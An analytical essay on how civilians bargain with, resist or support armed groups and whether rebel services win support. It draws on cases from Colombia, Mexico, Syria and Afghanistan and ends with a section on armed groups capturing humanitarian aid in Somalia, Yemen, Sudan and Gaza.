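Minatti found that many people in Buenavista still approved of the FARC after it lost power. This is compatible with Kalyvas's theory, which is mainly about behaviour. Residents could keep their opinion and vote for a legal left-wing party, which was much safer than feeding guerrillas.

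### How a village can win better terms

Kalyvas explains why people obey an armed group, but groups with equally firm control can make very different demands. The FARC regulated far more of daily life in Librea than in neighbouring Zama. Arjona argues that such differences depend on how long the group expects to stay and how well the community already governs itself.

In Arjona's theory, armed groups want order because it helps them hold territory. Clear rules make it easier to notice who is helping the enemy, and people obey more willingly when they know what to expect. But order also requires the group to restrain itself, and, as in Olson's theory, the group benefits from restraint only if it expects to stay. Arjona expects disorder when another armed group competes for control, because the group then has to concentrate on defence and its time horizon shortens. She also expects it when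 discipline is poor, because fighters take what they want whatever their commanders have agreed.

A group that expects to stay would prefer rebelocracy, since broad control brings more information, recruits and money. It may settle for aliocracy if the community has effective and respected institutions, especially for settling disputes. People who trust their own judges have little need for the group's court, and they already have leaders who can organise resistance if the group tries to impose one.

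The threat can work even if nobody carries it out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose broad rule over a village is worth 10 to the group, minimal rule is worth 6, and collective resistance would reduce the value of broad rule by 8. If the chance of resistance to broad rule is p, broad rule is worth 10 − 8p on average. That is less than 6 whenever p is above 50%, so the group does better by leaving the village's institutions alone. But if the village controls an important road and broad rule is worth 15, the group will impose it even if resistance is certain.

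The villagers also need the group to recognise how united they are. If the group wrongly expects them to give in, their unity will not deter it, and they will have to resist. In a working paper, Arjona extends her theory to cover the strategic value of a place and what armed groups know about its institutions.

Arjona tested the theory in Colombia, using surveys, interviews and group discussions of local history in 74 communities. She collected the detailed data after developing the theory, which made it harder to fit the theory to the results. Her statistical analysis covered more than 100 pairings of an armed group with a community, according to Shesterinina (2018), in *Book Review*. She concluded that the theory holds across Colombia.

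She also traced events in three communities as a natural experiment, a comparison in which circumstances come close to random assignment. The same guerrillas controlled two of them, Librea and Zama, so the FARC's ideology cannot explain the difference between them. In Zama, residents recognised the authority of the peasant leaders. "They could not take that away from us," one leader told Arjona. He also said that people had to obey the guerrillas in some matters "because they have the weapons", which is what Kalyvas would expect.

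Three communities may still differ in ways nobody recorded, and residents who kept some independence may remember their old institutions as stronger than they were. Shesterinina adds that the theory leaves open how much collective resistance it takes to change a group's behaviour.

### Paying, talking and refusing

Civilians without strong institutions can still bargain, and many try to satisfy both sides. During the Spanish Civil War, troops from both armies camped in the hills near the village of Valdemora and demanded food. The mayor collected an equal amount from each family and sent it to them. The troops killed several people nearby who refused such demands.

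Civilians find it harder to hedge when one side can keep the other out, and hedging can involve them more deeply than they intended. Kalyvas describes a Nicaraguan peasant who happened to meet some contra rebels in a forest and gave them food. He became their courier and, two years later, under pressure from both the rebels and state security, a fighter.

Civilians can also give an armed group information that is true but useless, such as where soldiers were yesterday. This fails if the group has a better source. The Vietcong were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators in a government-held hamlet, and even one could expose a neighbour who was withholding information. Armed groups may treat silence as betrayal, because a fighter can die if nobody warns him about an ambush.

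Villagers can also have someone negotiate for them. Ashley Jackson's research in Afghanistan describes elders bargaining with Taliban commanders over issues such as keeping schools open. They had less success with schooling for older girls, which the Taliban rarely allowed. Where Taliban courts had displaced the elders' councils, villages had fewer people who could do this.

Refusing together is riskier, but it can protect people whom an armed group might otherwise target one by one. Oliver Kaplan, a political scientist who studied Colombian communities that tried to stay out of the war, argues that organisation helps people overcome fear. One such community, a peasant association founded in the Carare valley in 1987, told guerrillas, paramilitaries and soldiers that it would support none of them. When an armed group accused a resident of helping its enemy, the association investigated and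 could vouch for him. This gave the armed group an alternative to denunciations and residents some protection from false ones.

It did not always protect the association's leaders. In 1990 gunmen murdered three of them and a journalist who was with them. San José de Apartadó, which declared itself a peace community in 1997, also suffered repeated killings. In 2005 soldiers and paramilitaries killed eight people there, including one of its leaders. According to Kaplan, cited in Florea and Malejacq's *The Supply and Demand of Rebel Governance* (2024), such communities are hard to hold together because they have little to offer members in return for taking part, and their commitment to nonviolence prevents them from using force against members who break the rules.

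Some people leave, but they need money and somewhere to go. A Vietcong member said that better-off peasants who disliked the communists often stayed because they could not afford to live in Saigon. Leaving can also strengthen the armed group. When wealthier Vietnamese peasants fled, the Vietcong had more land to give away.

### Villages that armed themselves

Civilians who take up arms can protect themselves, but they can also become another armed group for their neighbours to fear. In Ugrak, a village in Turkey, the government armed the Guclu family to fight Kurdish insurgents. Families who left said the Guclus had used their new powers to take land and houses from them. Insurgents also tend to attack villages that form militias for the government, so a village that arms itself may end up in more danger.

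Indigenous communities in the Mexican state of Guerrero reduced the risk of abuse by keeping their police under the control of local assemblies. Guillermo Trejo and Shannan Mattiace describe this system, the CRAC-PC, in LASA Forum's *Criminal Governance in Latin America* (2022). The system began in 1995 and covered more than 20 municipalities by 2022. Assemblies elect unpaid officers for two years and can remove them. Regional assemblies judge the most serious cases, and offenders do public work, such as repairing roads and schools, instead of going to prison.

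The communities also work together when a criminal group enters the area. Villagers raise the alarm by radio, and police from other communities block the exits. Between 2007 and 2012, the system's 11 original municipalities averaged 11.8 murders related to organised crime per 100,000 people. The rate was twice as high in neighbouring municipalities and eight times as high in Tierra Caliente, in the north-west of the state.

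The comparison does not prove that the police kept the cartels out, since traffickers may have had more reason to fight over Tierra Caliente. Later events make that explanation of the police's role more convincing. From 2013 the state government tried to bring the system under its control and won over one of its leading coordinators. Another prominent leader left to found a rival force that did not answer to the assemblies. Offenders persuaded judges to release them from community sentences. In 2019 gunmen killed a coordinator who had accused a colleague of working with organised criminals, and that December the Jalisco New Generation Cartel released a video of its armed convoy inside the system's territory.

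Cartels were spreading through much of Mexico in those years, so they might have come anyway. But Trejo and Mattiace make a good case that the state did much of the damage by dividing the people who had kept the cartels out. The system began to recover in 2021, after Mexico's Supreme Court struck down a state reform that had put it under the authority of the ordinary police and courts. Its regional offices elected new leaders and resumed monthly meetings to share information.

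### When people want rebels to govern

Some people ask for rebel rule rather than resist it. Florea and Malejacq argue that this demand depends on how people see the state and how well they think the rebels fit their own values, identity and preferred way of organising public life. Where the fit is poor, civilians may tolerate the rebels if the alternative is chaos, but hold out for self-government if they can organise.

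| How people see the state | Demand if the rebels fit local values | Demand if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Effective, inclusive and legitimate | None | None |
| Failed or collapsed | High, as in Somaliland in 1991 | Moderate if people cannot organise, as in Derna, Libya; none if they can, as in Idlib |
| Predatory, repressive or discriminatory | High, as among Sri Lanka's Tamils | Moderate, as in Raqqa, Syria, under Kurdish-led forces; none if the rebels seem worse than the state |
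| Distant, and people prefer to avoid it | High if people reject only the state's kind of authority, as in Ayacucho, Peru | None, as in remote parts of Afghanistan |

In Somaliland, the rebels consulted clan elders and began building a government at the elders' request. The Kurdish-led forces were much less welcome in mostly Arab Raqqa, where a Syrian journalist called them "the best of the worst".

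Demand can also fade. Shining Path's early activists in Ayacucho offered farming advice, literacy teaching and basic medical care, but the group's punishments became crueller over the years, which would have made it a poorer fit with villagers' values. Kalyvas cites a different reason why many Peruvian peasants moved towards the army: by 1990, most villagers realised it was not about to collapse. Both changes pushed people in the same direction, so we cannot tell from the shift which mattered more.

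Silence is even harder to interpret. Derna's conservative Islamist residents did not organise against the largely secular force that captured the area in 2018, and Florea and Malejacq suggest that some may have wanted its rule. Kalyvas would expect the same silence from people who hated their new rulers but were too afraid to resist. Florea and Malejacq acknowledge that demand is difficult to observe, and recommend looking at surveys, petitions and protests.

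The repeated protests in Idlib were a much clearer signal, but they did not end HTS's control there.

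## Do services cause support?

The protests in Idlib showed what some residents thought of HTS. Opinion under armed rule is seldom so visible, which makes it hard to tell whether services win an armed group support. Services may earn loyalty. But if protection is a business, a group can profit from services whether or not residents are grateful. And if control comes first, as Kalyvas argues, both the services and the obedience may result from it.

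Armed groups often think that providing services wins them support. Gang leaders in Medellín, for example, said that keeping order made residents more loyal. In *Governing for Revolution*, the political scientist Megan Stewart writes that most scholars of rebel groups have assumed much the same. In their account, services make a group popular, popularity leads civilians to give it information, money and recruits, and this help wins wars. Any of these steps could fail even if the others hold.

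### Why it is hard to test

Armed groups choose where to provide services, and they tend to choose places where they are already strong. *Doing Good while Killing* (Asal, Flanigan and Szekely, 2020) studied 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012, of which only 31 provided services to civilians in at least one year. For a group with no allies, the estimated chance of providing services in a given year was 1.6% if it had neither territory nor a foreign state's backing, 5.7% if it had only territory, 10.7% if it had only backing, and 31.1% if it had both.

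Asal and colleagues think that groups with territory provide services to show they can govern. But such groups can also punish people, so obedience there may have nothing to do with the services. Bias can also make services look less effective than they are. If a group opens clinics in hostile villages to win them over, a survey might make it look as if the clinics caused the hostility.

Frightened people also give safe answers. Researchers in Mexico used list experiments to deal with this, and two other methods are common. One is the randomised response survey, in which each person rolls a die that the interviewer cannot see. She says "yes" if she rolls a one, "no" if she rolls a six, and otherwise tells the truth. Suppose 180 of 600 people say yes. About 100 of them said it because they rolled a one, so about 80 of the 400 people who answered truthfully said yes, or 20%.

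In an endorsement experiment, researchers ask everyone about the same policy but tell a random half that an armed group supports it. If the policy is less popular in that half, the group's name has probably put people off. *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (Lyall, Zhou and Imai, 2020) used this method in Afghanistan, along with randomized response, in which people privately roll a die and those who roll a one are told to say yes whatever they think. Neither method is perfect. For example, someone who rolls a one may still be too scared to say yes.

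Another difficulty is that "support" covers very different things. Lyall and colleagues count both agreement with a group's political aims and willingness to help it in ways that range from giving food to joining an attack. People can agree with a group without helping it, and they may feed its fighters every week despite hating them.

Participation that looks willing may be coerced, so it can be a misleading sign of support. *Local Institutions and Armed Group Presence in Colombia* compares neighbouring rural communities that were socially and economically similar but differed in whether an armed group was present. People took part in local organisations, especially political ones, more where an armed group was present. A likelier explanation than enthusiasm is that armed groups had captured the organisations and coerced people into taking part.

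### Judging imaginary armed groups

Researchers can avoid these problems by asking people about hypothetical armed groups. They can then randomly assign which groups provide services, and respondents can criticise the groups more safely. De Bruin, Levy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Out-Competing Rivals*, surveying nearly 2,400 people in 54 Colombian municipalities where at least two armed groups had recently been present.

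Interviewers described two imaginary groups at a time and asked respondents which was worse and how negatively they viewed each one. Most respondents judged five pairs. The descriptions varied at random in what the group provided, how it made rules, who supported it, how violently it punished people, and its politics. The table shows how each feature changed the chance that respondents judged a group worse, as De Bruin, Levy and colleagues report in *Supplementary Appendices*.

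| Feature of the group | Compared with a group that | Change in the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes with little violence | Punishes with a lot of violence | −13.1 points |
| Provides roads | Provides very few services | −10.0 points |
| Provides medicine | Provides very few services | −8.2 points |
| Resolves disputes | Provides very few services | −7.1 points |
| Consults local leaders | Ignores the community when making rules | −6.0 points |
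| Makes rules that reflect local traditions | Ignores the community when making rules | −5.1 points |
| Has the support of friends and family | Has few supporters | −1.6 points |
| Is left-wing | Takes no political position | +1.8 points |

Roads make roughly the difference between losing 56% of comparisons and losing 46%. The last two effects are too small to be reliable, since neither remains statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. Hearing that other people supported a group made little difference, which is some evidence against the idea that popularity spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

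Restraint mattered more than any single service. Dispute resolution, which helped the Taliban a great deal, ranked last of the three services here. It did slightly better than medicine when respondents rated how negatively they saw each group, but the services differed little on either measure. People may also value courts for their speed and honesty, which a phrase in a survey cannot convey.

These results show that services make an armed group look less bad, which falls well short of support. Respondents had to choose the worse of two groups even if they loathed both, and someone who judged a road-building group less harshly might still report it to the police. Like Brooke's experiment in Egypt, this one measured reactions to a description of services. People who had used a clinic for years might respond more or less strongly.

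Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes in the American Political Science Review* (2025) concludes more boldly that armed groups gain substantially from offering services, while governments often struggle to win support with aid. But studies of government aid usually look at real money and programmes, which can disappoint people. The services in the Colombian experiment were imaginary, so participants could not be disappointed by problems such as a long wait for a road.

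The researchers also replaced three municipalities and 12 hamlets that were too dangerous to visit, so the results may not apply where armed groups are most threatening.

The researchers had expected people in areas that the FARC once ruled to care more about services and consultation, because they had seen an armed group provide them. They found no such difference, and no clear sign that victims of the conflict weighed the features differently from other people.

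### Two villages and a city

Real armed groups usually change several things at once, so researchers doing case studies have to work out which change mattered. Minatti did this for Buenavista and Santa Rosa, the two Colombian communities where approval of the FARC diverged after the army pushed it back.

The FARC's treatment of residents changed in much the same way in both places, so it does not explain the difference. In the early 1990s the FARC held meetings, kept order and provided services, and many people approved of it. Minatti accepts that these benefits may have helped it win support. As the army closed in later that decade, the guerrillas armed local young men, who stole, extorted money and killed people. In Santa Rosa the FARC murdered a mayor who refused to resign. The group lost credibility in both communities.

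Approval of the FARC recovered only in Buenavista, which lay high in the marshlands on a route the army wanted to cut off. The army built a base nearby and banned union meetings. A community leader said that soldiers shot young peasants and passed them off as guerrillas killed in combat. The army was much less present in Santa Rosa. By then the FARC was too weak to offer either place security or services, so benefits it was providing at the time cannot explain the difference in approval.

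Past benefits might still have played a part. One leader in Buenavista remembered that the guerrillas had kept cattle theft and robbery under control, and that the area used to be very safe. Harsh treatment by the army may have made people think better of those years. If so, the FARC's old services and the army's repression both contributed to support for the left. Buenavista also has only about a hundred inhabitants, so a few families could greatly change the left's share of the vote there.

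The case of Raqqa, in northern Syria, suggests that more services don't always mean more support. Three groups controlled the city in turn during the civil war, and Stewart finds that the one that governed least was the most popular. That group, the Free Syrian Army, was a loose collection of rebels that included many defected soldiers, and it left most local affairs to civilians. About 35 organisations unconnected to it ran the city, and their members elected a council.

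The Islamic State then took Raqqa and governed far more extensively. Within three months, water, electricity and bread were readily available and schools had reopened. It also had an office for complaints about services. Yet residents resisted its rule, sometimes violently. The Kurdish-led forces that captured the city in 2017 opened hospitals, set up courts and regulated food prices. They too faced a mass demonstration, where protesters accused them of atrocities and of recruiting children.

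People in Raqqa may have been grateful for bread and electricity. But the Islamic State was extraordinarily brutal, and civilians had run services themselves under the Free Syrian Army. Stewart relies on accounts by scholars, journalists and activists, who may have heard more from opponents of the later rulers than from people who quietly accepted them. Still, the case suggests that residents care who runs a service and what rules come with it.

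### Why some groups govern unpopularly

Some groups at war adopt unpopular policies, which is puzzling if such policies cause resistance. Stewart explains this by distinguishing programmes that meet basic needs from those that disrupt how people live. Food and dispute resolution are usually welcome. Land reform takes property from one family to give to another, and rebel attempts to change women's position angered men in Sri Lanka, China, Eritrea and Kurdish-controlled Syria. Rebels lose goodwill by running these programmes, and they may need armed men to enforce them.

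Rebels could put off such changes until they had won. But the Islamic State and the leading faction in the Kurdish-led forces were revolutionary movements that wanted to remake society during the war and were willing to lose some support to do it. Groups like these provide services partly to put their beliefs into practice, so their schools may teach what parents do not want their children to learn.

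This helps explain why research on services can seem contradictory. If a dataset counts a vaccination campaign and a compulsory school curriculum as the same kind of governance, the effects of popular and unpopular programmes may cancel out, leaving no overall effect on support.

### Cash and training in Kandahar

Lyall and colleagues tested what happens when people actually receive help. They studied 2,597 young people in and around Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, with an average age of 20. Most were poor, and about half had fled fighting. A charity, Mercy Corps, ran vocational courses for them in government-owned centres, on subjects from tailoring to mobile phone repair. The researchers randomly assigned each person a place on a course, a single payment of $75, both or neither.

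The $75 payment was worth about four months' wages for an unskilled labourer. A Taliban fighter in Kandahar typically earned $15–25 a month, when he was paid. If poverty was driving young people towards the insurgents, the payment was large enough to make a difference for a while. The researchers interviewed participants two weeks after the payment and again eight months after the programme.

| What participants received | Effect on their livelihood | Effect on their views |
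|---|---|---|
| Training only | Slight improvement | Little change |
| Cash only | No lasting improvement | More support for the government at first, then more for the Taliban |
| Training and cash | No improvement | More support for the government for at least eight months |

The reversal among people who got only cash went beyond a return to their old opinions. They became more willing to donate money to the Taliban, angrier with the government and more likely to have disputes with police and local leaders. A sudden gift may have raised hopes that the government then disappointed.

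The young people who received both kinds of help became more supportive of the government, though their incomes did not rise. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that aid works by making people better off and therefore grateful. Lyall and colleagues suggest that the programme instead gave them evidence that the government was competent and committed to the area. A course lasting three to six months gave officials more chances to make that impression than a single payment did.

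They acknowledge that part of this explanation is speculative, because they had not set it out before the trial. Because of clerical errors, only 1,168 participants could enter the draw for cash, so the cash results rest on less than half the sample. The messages about the payment also said that it came from a foreign donor, which makes it less clear why the government got either credit or blame.

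The trial tested aid associated with a government, and an armed group's services might work differently. But if the explanation is right, it should also apply to armed groups, and would help explain why a permanent clinic seems to improve a group's reputation more than a food parcel does.

### From opinions to behaviour

There is much less evidence that services change people's behaviour than that they change opinions, because behaviour under armed rule depends heavily on what is safe.

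Courts are the service with the best claim to causing support, since violent disputes became less common where the Taliban's judges arrived. But fewer violent disputes among villagers do not show that they did more for the Taliban out of gratitude.

Help from respected local people also seems to matter. The Colombian finding was that people judge a group less harshly when it consults local leaders, but their help can also bring the group more money. Armed groups often let customary chiefs handle part of village government, and Henn, Marchais and Mugaruka (2024) found that chiefs' efforts to make an armed group seem legitimate enabled it to expand its taxes over time.

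Violence can make people less willing to obey armed groups. In *Conflict Victimization and Civilian Obedience*, Agneman (2022) ran an experiment with residents of Meta, a part of Colombia that the war hit hard, to see who would disobey armed actors. People who had suffered in the conflict disobeyed more, possibly because they wanted revenge, although past violence might also have taught them to fear punishment. Defying an armed group is much safer in an experiment than in a village it controls, so some of these people might well obey in daily life and defy the group only when it weakened.

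If services brought in enough willing help, the groups that provided them should be stronger in battle. *Rebel governance*, another study by Stewart, tests this with an original dataset of rebel services. It finds no relationship between services and military strength or, in some tests, a negative one. This is surprising because strong groups can provide services more easily, which should produce a positive relationship even if the services had no effect. One possible reason is that a group that pays teachers has less money for ammunition. Weak groups may also turn to services because they need civilians' help the most.

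Services may still be useful to rebels. A court may help them find informers, and a school may raise a generation that shares their beliefs, even if neither makes them stronger within a few years. But Stewart's results provide little evidence for the usual claim that services win popular support and that this support wins wars.

### What would settle the question

The case that services improve people's opinion of an armed group is strongest when the services meet ordinary needs and keep going, and when the group punishes people sparingly and listens to local leaders. Even then, people may only dislike the group less. It is much less certain that gratitude for a clinic or a road leads people to hide fighters, pay taxes willingly or keep quiet when the police ask questions.

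To test whether services cause support, researchers would need to compare people who received an armed group's services by chance with similar people who did not, and see what both did when defiance was fairly safe. Researchers probably could not get a militia to open clinics at random, but they can assign a government programme at random. In 2018 and 2019, researchers tested a government programme called ComunPaz in 149 Colombian communities, according to EGAP's *How can states consolidate peace after civil war*. The programme, which aimed to improve security and justice in areas the FARC had left, improved the way communities resolved disputes and raised trust in some state institutions.

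ComunPaz is useful here mainly for how the researchers measured its effects. In *Preventing Rebel Resurgence after Civil War*, Blair, Moscoso and colleagues (2022) used list and endorsement experiments to ask about armed groups indirectly. They also used a petition calling for municipal authorities to play a larger part in settling local disputes, and WhatsApp groups for coordinating with those authorities. Signing a petition takes more commitment than giving an interviewer a polite answer.

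Armed groups sometimes create nearly random experiments by accident. The Taliban rotated their judges, so whether a family won a land case may have depended partly on which judge was in the district at the time. If records survive, researchers could compare families who won with similar families who lost before a different judge. This would show whether winning a case made people more helpful to the Taliban, but not how the courts affected neighbours who never used them.

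For those neighbours, one could compare villages where a group opened clinics early with villages where it opened them late for some unrelated reason, such as a shortage of nurses. The comparison would be most useful after the group had left and could no longer punish anyone. If people in the villages with early clinics still hid its members and refused to inform on them, the clinics would probably have earned some loyalty. If they behaved like people in the other villages as soon as the fighters had gone, Kalyvas would have the better explanation.

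## Who gains when outsiders pay: the capture of humanitarian aid

Hezbollah and the Muslim Brotherhood built their own clinics, but in many wars foreign donors pay for the food and medicine, and aid agencies deliver them. An armed group can still benefit through aid capture. It can tax food convoys, which raises money but gives it little hold over the families who eat the food. It gains that hold if it helps decide which families get the food, even if it takes none for itself.

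### From permits to public credit

An aid agency usually needs the local ruler's permission to work, and the ruler can charge for it. The power to withdraw that permission is worth more than the fee, because an agency that could lose its whole operation finds it harder to refuse other demands. In February 2025, the Hamas-run health ministry in Gaza told the charity Action Against Hunger to get operating licences or risk suspension. *Continuing Oversight of U.S.-Funded Aid Programming in Gaza* (Bottary, 2026) lists this and similar incidents. Sean Bottary, who runs investigations for the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), wrote the memo, and the Washington Free Beacon, a news site, published it.

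Once an agency is at work, the group may ask for its list of recipients. Controlling the list would let the group add supporters and remove critics. In March 2025 a man who claimed to represent Gaza's social development ministry asked the French charity ACTED for its lists so that he could remove duplicates. That can be a sensible aim, since two charities may be feeding the same family. But he also named families he wanted ACTED to help, and in April he warned that the police would stop its work if it withheld the information.

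Armed groups can also benefit from aid agencies' jobs and contracts. A group can reward its followers with paid aid jobs, take a cut from a haulage firm, and learn a lot from an employee inside the agency. It may also charge for escorting convoys. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, suspended work in much of southern Somalia in January 2010 after armed groups demanded $20,000 every six months for security and told it to dismiss its female staff. If the groups were selling protection from their own fighters, the security fee was a racket by Tilly's test.

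Diversion is simpler, since the group takes goods for its fighters or sells them. Blocking aid to a disloyal area earns the group nothing and may lose it some fees, but it punishes civilians and weakens rivals there. Taking public credit is the most direct attempt to turn aid into legitimacy, and it requires almost no effort. An official may stand beside the lorry during a distribution, or tell people that his movement persuaded the foreigners to come.

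Control over the list of aid recipients can matter more to an armed group than a levy on the aid. Suppose an agency gives 10,000 families a food parcel worth $50 every month. A 5% levy would bring the group $25,000 a month. Control over the list would bring in no money directly, but any family that offended the group could lose $600 worth of food a year. The group would need to remove only a few families to make the others careful. Families who depend on the group in this way may obey it without feeling any gratitude.

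### Somalia, Yemen, Afghanistan and Sudan

In Somalia, armed groups may have received only a small part of the stolen food. UN sanctions monitors reported in March 2010 that up to half of WFP's food aid there was being diverted. Their sources estimated that local partner organisations and WFP's local staff took about 30% of the aid, hauliers took 10%, and the armed group controlling the area took 5–10%. Three businessmen held about 80% of WFP's transport contracts, which were worth some $200 million. WFP said that the evidence did not support these estimates.

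On top of its general taxes, Al-Shabaab demanded registration fees of up to $10,000 from aid agencies, according to a 2013 ODI study by Ashley Jackson and Abdi Aynte. In November 2011, during a famine, it banned 16 aid organisations, which suggests it was willing to give up income to keep out foreigners it distrusted.

The Houthis, an armed movement that governs Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and most of the country's people, fought hardest over the lists of aid recipients. The World Food Programme surveyed recipients at seven distribution centres in Sanaa in 2018 and found that as many as 60% had not received their food. It wanted to register people by fingerprint and iris scan, and when the Houthis resisted, it suspended food aid to 850,000 people in the city in June 2019. It resumed the aid that August after they reached an agreement.

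The Houthis also demanded a 2% levy on aid projects but dropped it in early 2020 under pressure from donors. The argument over who should get aid was still going in December 2023, when WFP paused general food distribution in the north, partly for lack of money and partly because the Houthis had not agreed to cut the number of recipients from 9.5 million to 6.5 million. They may have valued control over people more than the levy. But false names on a list make theft easier, so money could also explain their resistance.

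The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) reported in 2024 that organisations carrying out American aid projects had paid the Taliban's government at least $10.9 million in taxes, fees, duties and utility charges since August 2021. That was well under 1% of American aid over the period, although it left out payments by many UN agencies. More seriously, SIGAR found in 2025 that the Taliban used force and their power over aid organisations to direct help towards favoured communities, often Pashtun ones, and away from minorities such as the Hazara. The 2025 report drew on interviews with Afghans, aid workers and officials.

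Both sides in Sudan's war have blocked aid. The army-led government closed the Adré crossing from Chad into Darfur between February and August 2024, arguing that its enemy, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), used it to bring in weapons. The RSF besieged the city of El Fasher for about 18 months before capturing it in October 2025, and residents resorted to eating animal feed during the siege. The RSF has its own relief agency, and aid workers told Reuters in early 2025 that the agency wanted higher fees and more control over local hiring. The RSF was preparing a rival government at the time, so getting international organisations to register with it may have mattered more to it than the fees. In August 2024, Reuters reported that the World Food Programme was investigating whether its own officials in Sudan had hidden the army's part in obstructing aid.

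### How much aid did Hamas take?

Nobody has established how much aid Hamas diverted in Gaza after the war began in October 2023. Israel has made the largest claims. On 12 June 2025, the Israeli army (IDF, 2025) said that captured documents proved Hamas had decided to take between 15% and more than 25% of the aid entering the territory, for its fighters or for sale. According to *Captured papers expose international Gaza aid went directly to Hamas* (Kleiman, 2025), the Wall Street Journal reported from internal Hamas documents that, until about April 2024, Hamas sent its military wing up to 25% of the aid under Hamas's control. That could be a much smaller share of all the aid that entered Gaza.

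A bureau of USAID reached a very different result later that June. It reviewed 156 thefts or losses of American-funded supplies that its partner organisations had reported between October 2023 and May 2025, and found no reports alleging that Hamas had benefited. The Times of Israel's *USAID finds no proof Hamas systematically loots aid*, which carries Reuters' account, gives this breakdown:

| Whom or what the bureau held responsible | Incidents |
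|---|---|
| Unknown | 63 |
| Armed people, including gangs | 35 |
| Unarmed people | 25 |
| Israeli military action | 11 |
| Corrupt subcontractors | 11 |
| Corrupt aid workers | 5 |
| Other | 6 |

The bureau counted at least 44 losses that the Israeli army had caused directly or indirectly, for example by making convoys use dangerous roads. But it could not definitively attribute most incidents, because partners often found goods missing without seeing who took them. Its staff had also lost access to classified intelligence. The State Department rejected the findings and said videos showed Hamas looting aid, but did not provide any.

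Some Israeli officers privately agreed with part of the American analysis. Two senior officers and two other Israelis told the New York Times in July 2025 that the army had never found evidence that Hamas systematically stole aid from the UN, according to Ynet News' *IDF senior officials to New York Times*. They said Hamas did steal from smaller organisations, which did not always have staff present to supervise distribution. If so, the captured documents and the USAID review could both be largely right, because they would describe different supplies.

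Armed gangs took a lot of the aid. *Looting cripples food supply in Gaza despite Israeli pledge to tackle gangs* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2024) reports that UN agencies and charities counted $9.5 million of goods lost to attacks and looting in October 2024, nearly a quarter of that month's aid. An internal UN memo named Yasser Abu Shabab, whom Hamas had once jailed, as the main figure behind the systematic looting, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by Stars and Stripes (2024). His gang worked in an area that the Israeli army patrolled, and the memo suggested the army might be tolerating or protecting such gangs. The army denied this and said it had targeted looters. An Israeli official said some looters had connections to Hamas and some did not. In June 2025 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged supporting clans opposed to Hamas.

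Hungry civilians also emptied lorries. Between 19 May and 1 August 2025, people stopped 1,753 of the 2,010 UN lorries that had collected aid at the crossings. The UN counts together lorries intercepted "peacefully by hungry people or forcefully by armed actors", so the total shows how little aid arrived as planned but not how much went to Hamas. The Algemeiner's *UN Data* (2025) nonetheless describes all the aid on these lorries as stolen.

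USAID's inspector general kept investigating and received complete answers from six charities. None reported interference by Hamas's military wing or the seizure of a shipment at a checkpoint, but four reported demands from Hamas-run ministries or police, including the requests for licences and lists. Four UN agencies gave only partial replies, according to an earlier part of *Continuing Oversight of U.S.-Funded Aid Programming in Gaza* (Bottary, 2026), and none reported any attempt by Hamas to interfere. WFP had not supplied the requested information.

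People disagree about what the lack of reports means. The USAID bureau thought that its partners, if anything, reported too much theft by terrorist organisations, because they feared losing American money for failing to report it. USAID OIG (2026), the inspector general's office, suspects the UN of reporting too little. Only two of the 17 misconduct reports it received about Gaza between October 2023 and July 2024 came from UN organisations, which had received more than half of USAID's funding there. The office is investigating allegations of theft by Hamas and plans an audit of how much aid disappeared and why. Hamas's share remains unknown until the office has results.

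Hamas makes money from commercial goods more openly. An economy ministry official told the Associated Press that the Hamas-run government takes up to 20% of the price of smuggled goods if the merchant declares them, and 80% if inspectors find them undeclared. Two other officials estimated that this had brought in up to $100 million since the October 2025 ceasefire, and said the money helped pay for social services and civil servants' salaries (Magdy, 2026, *Prices soar as Gaza smuggling booms*). These goods are expensive largely because Israel restricts them, so restrictions meant to weaken Hamas can also increase what it earns on each item.

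In October 2026 merchants in Gaza stopped arranging deliveries, reportedly because Hamas was demanding about 10,000 shekels ($3,200) a lorry. Hamas denied imposing a tax and described the payments as voluntary contributions to a relief fund, according to Naharnet's *Israel says commercial goods not entering Gaza over Hamas tax dispute* (2026). The merchants resumed work after Hamas dropped the demand, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gaza merchants resume aid deliveries after Hamas drops NIS 10k. truck tax*. Like Somalia's lorry drivers, and unlike families waiting for food parcels, the merchants had bargaining power because they could withhold their business.

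### When aid improved opinions of rebel councils

Taking money or food from an aid programme does not improve anyone's opinion of an armed group. Research on opposition councils in Syria's civil war comes closer to showing when outside aid earns a ruler approval. These councils ran local services in rebel-held areas with support from foreign donors who wanted them to succeed.

*Winning Hearts and Minds for Rebel Rulers* (2021) found that aid improved residents' opinions of the councils where no armed rivals contested the area, but not where rebel groups were fighting one another. The researchers interviewed residents of Aleppo and the town of Saraqeb to find out why. They argue that rebels lose credibility when they cannot protect people, and that fighting makes services harder to deliver. When several groups compete in the same town, residents may also not know whom to thank.

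A companion study, *The effects of foreign aid on rebel governance*, used data from residents of 27 rebel-held communities between 2014 and 2016. According to Feinstein International Center's *Impact of foreign aid on rebel governance in Syria*, the study found that aid had a modest positive effect overall but worsened opinions of the institutions where residents did not accept them as their rightful rulers. Perhaps these residents saw the aid as foreign backing for people they already disliked.

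These results fit Kalyvas's view that secure control comes before support, but they also suggest that control alone is not enough to win support. Donors tend to avoid dangerous places, so contested towns may have differed from the others in ways that also affected opinion. The councils were also civilian bodies that donors chose to help. An armed group that only taxes an aid convoy, or poses for photographs beside it, has a weaker claim to credit for the aid.

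### Leaving or staying

An agency that leaves stops the group from exploiting its aid, but the people who relied on the aid suffer first. WFP had already withdrawn from much of southern Somalia when drought struck, and American anti-terrorism rules made other agencies fear that paying al-Shabaab's fees might be illegal. About 258,000 people died in the famine of 2010–12. Drought, high food prices and al-Shabaab's bans all contributed, so nobody can say how many lives WFP would have saved by staying.

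An aid agency that stays may strengthen the armed group in charge even if nobody steals any aid. If foreigners feed the population, the group can spend its taxes on weapons instead of food, and it avoids the anger that hunger would cause. Monitoring cannot prevent this, because the food is reaching the people it is meant for.

Agencies therefore look for something in between. In Sanaa in 2019, WFP suspended general rations but kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant and nursing women. Agencies can also agree to refuse the same demands. An armed group loses little by expelling a charity that won't pay if another will take its place, but it may back down, as the Houthis did over the levy, if all the agencies threaten to leave.

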